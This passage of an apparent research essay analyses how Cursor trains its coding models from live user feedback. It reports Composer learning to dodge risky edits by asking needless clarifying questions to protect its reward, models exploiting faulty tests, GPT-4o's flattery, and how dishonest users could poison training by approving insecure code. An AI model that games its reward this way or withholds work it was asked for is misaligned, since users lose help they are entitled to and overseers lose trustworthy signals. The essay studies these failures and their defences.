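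Other results on overlong answers are mixed. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found clear benefits from dropping them from training when the limit was 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 the models tended to write longer answers. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), penalising them worked better than dropping them in the last stage of training. Cursor keeps overlong attempts when it trains Composer in simulations because dropping them brought no benefit in small tests, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Discarding a class of outcomes therefore doesn't always backfire, but the danger is greatest when the model can easily produce that class and would otherwise score badly.

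*Maco-RL* (2026) describes a problem closer to Cursor's, in which a grader penalised invalid tool use too little, contributing to repeated reward collapses. The developers then ended a run with zero reward as soon as the model wrote a malformed call. Training remained stable for the next 100 steps, but they had also tightened other checks and shortened the runs, so the new rule may not be the only cause. Zero also works as a penalty only if failures don't score below it, and in the table above it would still reward the model for breaking its calls.

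### Questions instead of edits

In the second failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which was valid behaviour. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so a bad edit could lower the reward. Cursor kept the examples of these questions in the training data, but the reward didn't penalise Composer for code it hadn't written.

Tab's reward has the same structure, with zero for showing nothing, but in Tab's case this is deliberate. A programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, but someone who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets an unnecessary question loses time and still has the bug.

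If a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, the model does best to ask whenever its chance of a good edit is below 50%. If an unnecessary question earns −0.4 instead, the model should attempt the edit whenever that chance is above 30%. The penalty can't be too large, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is really ambiguous.

In this simple version, the model would still edit whenever its chances were better than even. But Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to edit less never reversed, and that without intervention the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. They don't explain the quirk, but the real reward may have penalised bad edits much more than it rewarded good ones.

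Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised, but it hasn't published the new formula. The editing rate was a useful measure because it counts every response, whether or not the user reacts. The rate of broken tool calls has the same advantage, but an average reward doesn't, since it can rise just because the model avoids the cases that would lower it.

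Cursor's tests before a release would probably not have caught this. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a test for "eager editing", which checks whether the model leaves code alone when someone only asks a question. A model that edits too little would do well on that test. According to the report, the developers also watch for new habits during simulated training, such as using only the terminal, and sometimes add a reward to correct them.

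### Whether users could steer the loop

Neither of Cursor's posts reports a test of deliberate manipulation by users. A user could accept insecure code whenever Tab suggested it, or keep Composer's insecure edits and complain about secure ones. In the chat experiments on poisoning through ratings, insecure code was the only case where false ratings clearly changed a model's open-ended answers.

The amount of data should make such an attack harder. Jackson and colleagues say that their training signal is noisy and needs large batches to make progress, so a few accounts would have little effect on Composer's general behaviour. They might have more effect on its code for a library that few other people use. Cursor also wants to adapt Composer to particular organisations, which would give each user more influence. In a firm with 50 programmers, one dishonest employee would supply about 2% of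 the feedback.

Cursor may limit the influence of single accounts without disclosing it. It's also unclear how much user data it trains on. In *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a talk published by AI Engineer, Cursor's Lee Robinson describes thumbs ratings, written comments and A/B tests as sources of feedback, but this doesn't show that every interaction enters training. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar loop that updates a coding model from accepted and rejected suggestions. Researchers could study the attack without Cursor's help by adding dishonest users to that loop.

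### Does speed limit the damage or spread it?

Jackson and colleagues see real use as a safeguard because users who want to get something done notice when the model cheats. Each case becomes a kind of bug report, and Cursor can release a fix within hours. That argument depends on the reports reaching the training data, which did not happen for broken tool calls while Cursor was discarding them.

Research on simulated training supports quick repairs. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) let a model keep the reward when it exploited a faulty test, but repaired the test while training continued. Across 20 experiments, the share of such exploits fell from 36.9% to 0.06%. This worked better than penalising suspicious runs, filtering them out, or repairing the tests only before training. When the faulty reward comes from a user who approves of bad code,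 however, the developer has no test to repair.

Frequent updates also give a fault more chances to grow before anyone notices it. OpenAI took two or three days to recognise the flattery in GPT-4o. In three days, a system updated every five hours would go through 14 new versions, each trained partly on the behaviour of the one before. A fault that grew by 5% with each update would be five times as large within a week, whereas with weekly updates this would take almost eight months. Restoring an old version removes the fault from the model, but the operator also has to remove the records that the faulty versions produced.

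A fast loop also favours outcomes that arrive quickly. An edit that survives for an hour may contain a security flaw that someone finds a month later, by which time Cursor could have trained about 140 more versions. Payment firms have the same problem with chargebacks, but they know disputes will arrive and can wait for them. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in future, with less frequent but clearer feedback, which might force the loop to slow down.

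*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) is the closest independent study of repeated updates. It followed small language models through 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year, in which they did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on attempts that seemed successful. In one version, a separate model judged success from the user's reaction and wrongly counted polite thanks as approval. Three of the five lives in that version collapsed after the first night's training. For two weeks, a more careful judge kept four of five lives close to the results of training on true outcomes. Performance then declined slowly, even though the training data contained few errors.

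In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their task. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it selected for training, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. A programmer who accepts code without running it may give Cursor the same kind of mistaken approval.

These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and learned from a few dozen attempts a night, so they were far easier to damage than Composer, which learns from billions of tokens at a time. Kongsilp's results show that a single update can ruin a small model, but all the models updated equally often. To find out whether more frequent updates help or harm, someone would have to introduce the same fault into otherwise identical loops that update hourly, daily and weekly, and count how many users the fault affects before the operator repairs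 it.
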